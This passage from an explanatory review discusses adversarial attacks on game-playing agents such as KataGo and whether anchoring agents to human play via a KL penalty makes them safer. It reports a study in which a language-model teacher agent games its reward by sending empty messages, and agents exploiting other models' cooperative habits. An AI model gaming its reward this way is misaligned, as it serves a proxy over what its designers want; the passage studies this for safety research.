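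KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others:

- KataGo's own defence started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after more training against the defended program, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, an adversary won 92% of its games.
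- The researchers then set up an arms race, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but was vulnerable to new ones.
- They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design was to blame. It played at about the level of top humans but had the same weakness.

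Even when the three defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move, adversaries beat them in 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively. The defences did make attacks harder. In the arms race, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little compute. But each defence worked mainly against the version of the attack that the program had already seen.

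Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause. An agent that only plays an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may never explore positions where both are wrong. They suggest training with a wider range of opponents, or using methods such as DeepNash that aim more directly at an equilibrium.

Self-play reduces exploitability in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and then trained adversaries against saved versions of it. Adversaries won about one point per round against a version saved after 10,000 training steps and increasingly struggled against later versions. These adversaries were fairly small networks, so stronger ones might have found more weaknesses.

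*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adversaries in a two-player fighting game won 91% to 96% of their matches against agents whose two sides had learned independently. Human players also found simple tactics that beat the trained agents fairly consistently, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a human anchor. KataGo had no human anchor, the blueprint was trained only by imitation, and SearchBot differs from the blueprint in much more than anchor strength.

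*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* comes closer, because it compares similar driving agents with and without a human anchor. But none of the other cars in its tests was trying to cause a failure, and some were simple rule-based cars programmed to keep a safe distance.

In one example from that study, an unanchored agent drives through a narrow gap while an anchored one waits for the other cars to pass. Waiting is better among ordinary drivers, but a driver who knew the agent would always wait could cut in front of it every time. Only a test with an adversary could show whether this would harm the anchored agent more than risky manoeuvres would harm the unanchored one.

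A fair test would freeze two agents that differ only in λ and give an adversary the same amount of training against each. It would need several adversaries per agent, because a single one may fail to learn. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, three of the nine adversaries did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. A later adversary beat all of those versions, so they were less safe than the earlier results suggested.

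### Is human play safer ground?

One argument for an anchor is that an agent's networks are most reliable in situations like those they trained on. If they learned from human games, an agent that plays like a person will tend to stay in positions it judges accurately. But the anchor restrains only the agent's own moves, so an adversary can still force some unfamiliar positions by playing strange moves.

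The restraint is also weak in the strongest agents. For most of a game, Diplodocus chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. If the anchor gives an order a probability of one in a million, choosing it incurs a penalty of 0.0001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0014, where winning the game is worth 1. An estimated gain of about 0.14% of the value of a win is therefore enough for the agent to choose an order that people almost never give, even if the estimate is wrong.

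A second argument is that human habits have been tested against more varied opponents than a self-play agent's have. People play against different styles, and a habit that loses badly to one of them tends not to last. Results in Go partly support this. The adversaries that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. An agent that had learned to judge these positions as people do would not have this weakness.

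But imitation might not teach it that. An imitation policy learns which moves people chose, mostly in ordinary games, which are unlikely to contain many examples of the attack. KataGo trained on many positions built around the attack and still failed when an adversary varied them slightly. A network that saw only a few such positions in human games would probably not do better.

One argument against anchoring is that human habits are public. An attacker needs access to a self-play agent to find its private habits, but may be able to find the weaknesses of an agent that imitates people from human games alone, which are often freely available online.

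Gray and colleagues' results contain some evidence of this. Their planner calculated its replies from the blueprint, but it scored almost as well against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation agent (67.3%), as against the blueprint itself (69.3%). It scored 43.7% against a version of DipNet further trained by reinforcement learning, and only 11.1% against SearchBot. These differences partly reflect how strong each agent was. SearchBot scored about 51% against DipNet without specifically exploiting the blueprint. But the planner scored about 16 points higher, so some of what it had learned from one imitation of human play carried over to another.

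People can also err by being too trusting or too generous. In the games Piche and colleagues studied, reward-trained agents learned to exploit the cooperative habits of GPT-OSS-120B. False claims about agreements misled Cicero's imitation network, though its planner mostly resisted them. A policy that copies people faithfully would keep these weaknesses, even if they are too rare to matter in ordinary play.

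### Situations that people never reached

An imitation policy must make a prediction in every situation, including those absent from its data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty offers little control in such situations. They are concerned with an agent whose reward does not match what its designers want, but the argument also matters for an agent whose opponent can create unfamiliar situations on purpose.

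The problem arises because the imitation policy differs from the people it imitates. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the policy gives it a probability of 1% because there was too little data to rule the action out. An agent can then take that action 1% of the time without any penalty. Taking it every time gives a KL divergence from the imitation policy of ln 100, or about 4.6, although the agent's divergence from the people would be infinite.

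Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator, one that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and favours short programs. For any explanation that fits the human data, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts that people will do whatever earns the most reward. Since the event has never happened, both explanations fit the data equally well. The second needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator considers it less likely but cannot rule it out.

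If the extra instructions take 20 bits, for example, the second explanation has about one millionth the weight of the first. After the new event, an agent can follow the second explanation for any length of time with a total KL divergence of at most about 14. More human data does not change this calculation. It only reduces how often simple events happen for the first time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this reduction is extremely slow.

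No real imitation policy works like this ideal one, so the researchers looked for the same effect in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and rewarded it more when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, served as both the anchor and the student. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

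The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated empty replies as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also gave empty messages a high probability, so sending more added little divergence. Cicero's language model had a milder form of the same tendency, where one dull message made the next more likely.

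A divergence of 10 allows the agent to do in every conversation something that the anchor would do in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral above the agent 85% of the time with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the share of empty messages stayed about the same or rose. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per word is small.

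Applied to games, the argument suggests that an anchor is least informative in unfamiliar positions, where an adversary has most to gain. The anchor is based on good evidence of what people do in familiar positions, but in unfamiliar ones it spreads its probability over moves that the evidence doesn't rule out. The agent can then follow its reward estimates with little penalty, although those estimates are also likely to be at their worst there. This is an inference from the theory and a single language experiment, since Cohen and colleagues did not test an adversary.

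The order of the two policies in the KL term also matters. Cohen and colleagues put the agent's policy first, which makes the penalty infinite for any action the anchor never takes. The driving study puts the anchor first. In that order, an agent that follows the anchor 90% of the time and otherwise takes an action no person would take has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. This penalty mainly keeps the agent from abandoning human habits and does much less to stop it from adding new ones.

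Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It would keep a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If the set includes the true explanation, the agent diverges from people no more than it diverges from this imitator, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also applies to divergence from people. In unfamiliar situations, the imitator may rule out nearly every action, and the agent would then have to ask a person for help.

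Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent usually has nobody to ask during a game. Even a perfect version would solve only part of the problem. It could keep an agent from doing things that people never do, but the player who shows heads 70% of the time is making a common human mistake in a familiar situation, and an accurate imitation of human play would reproduce it.
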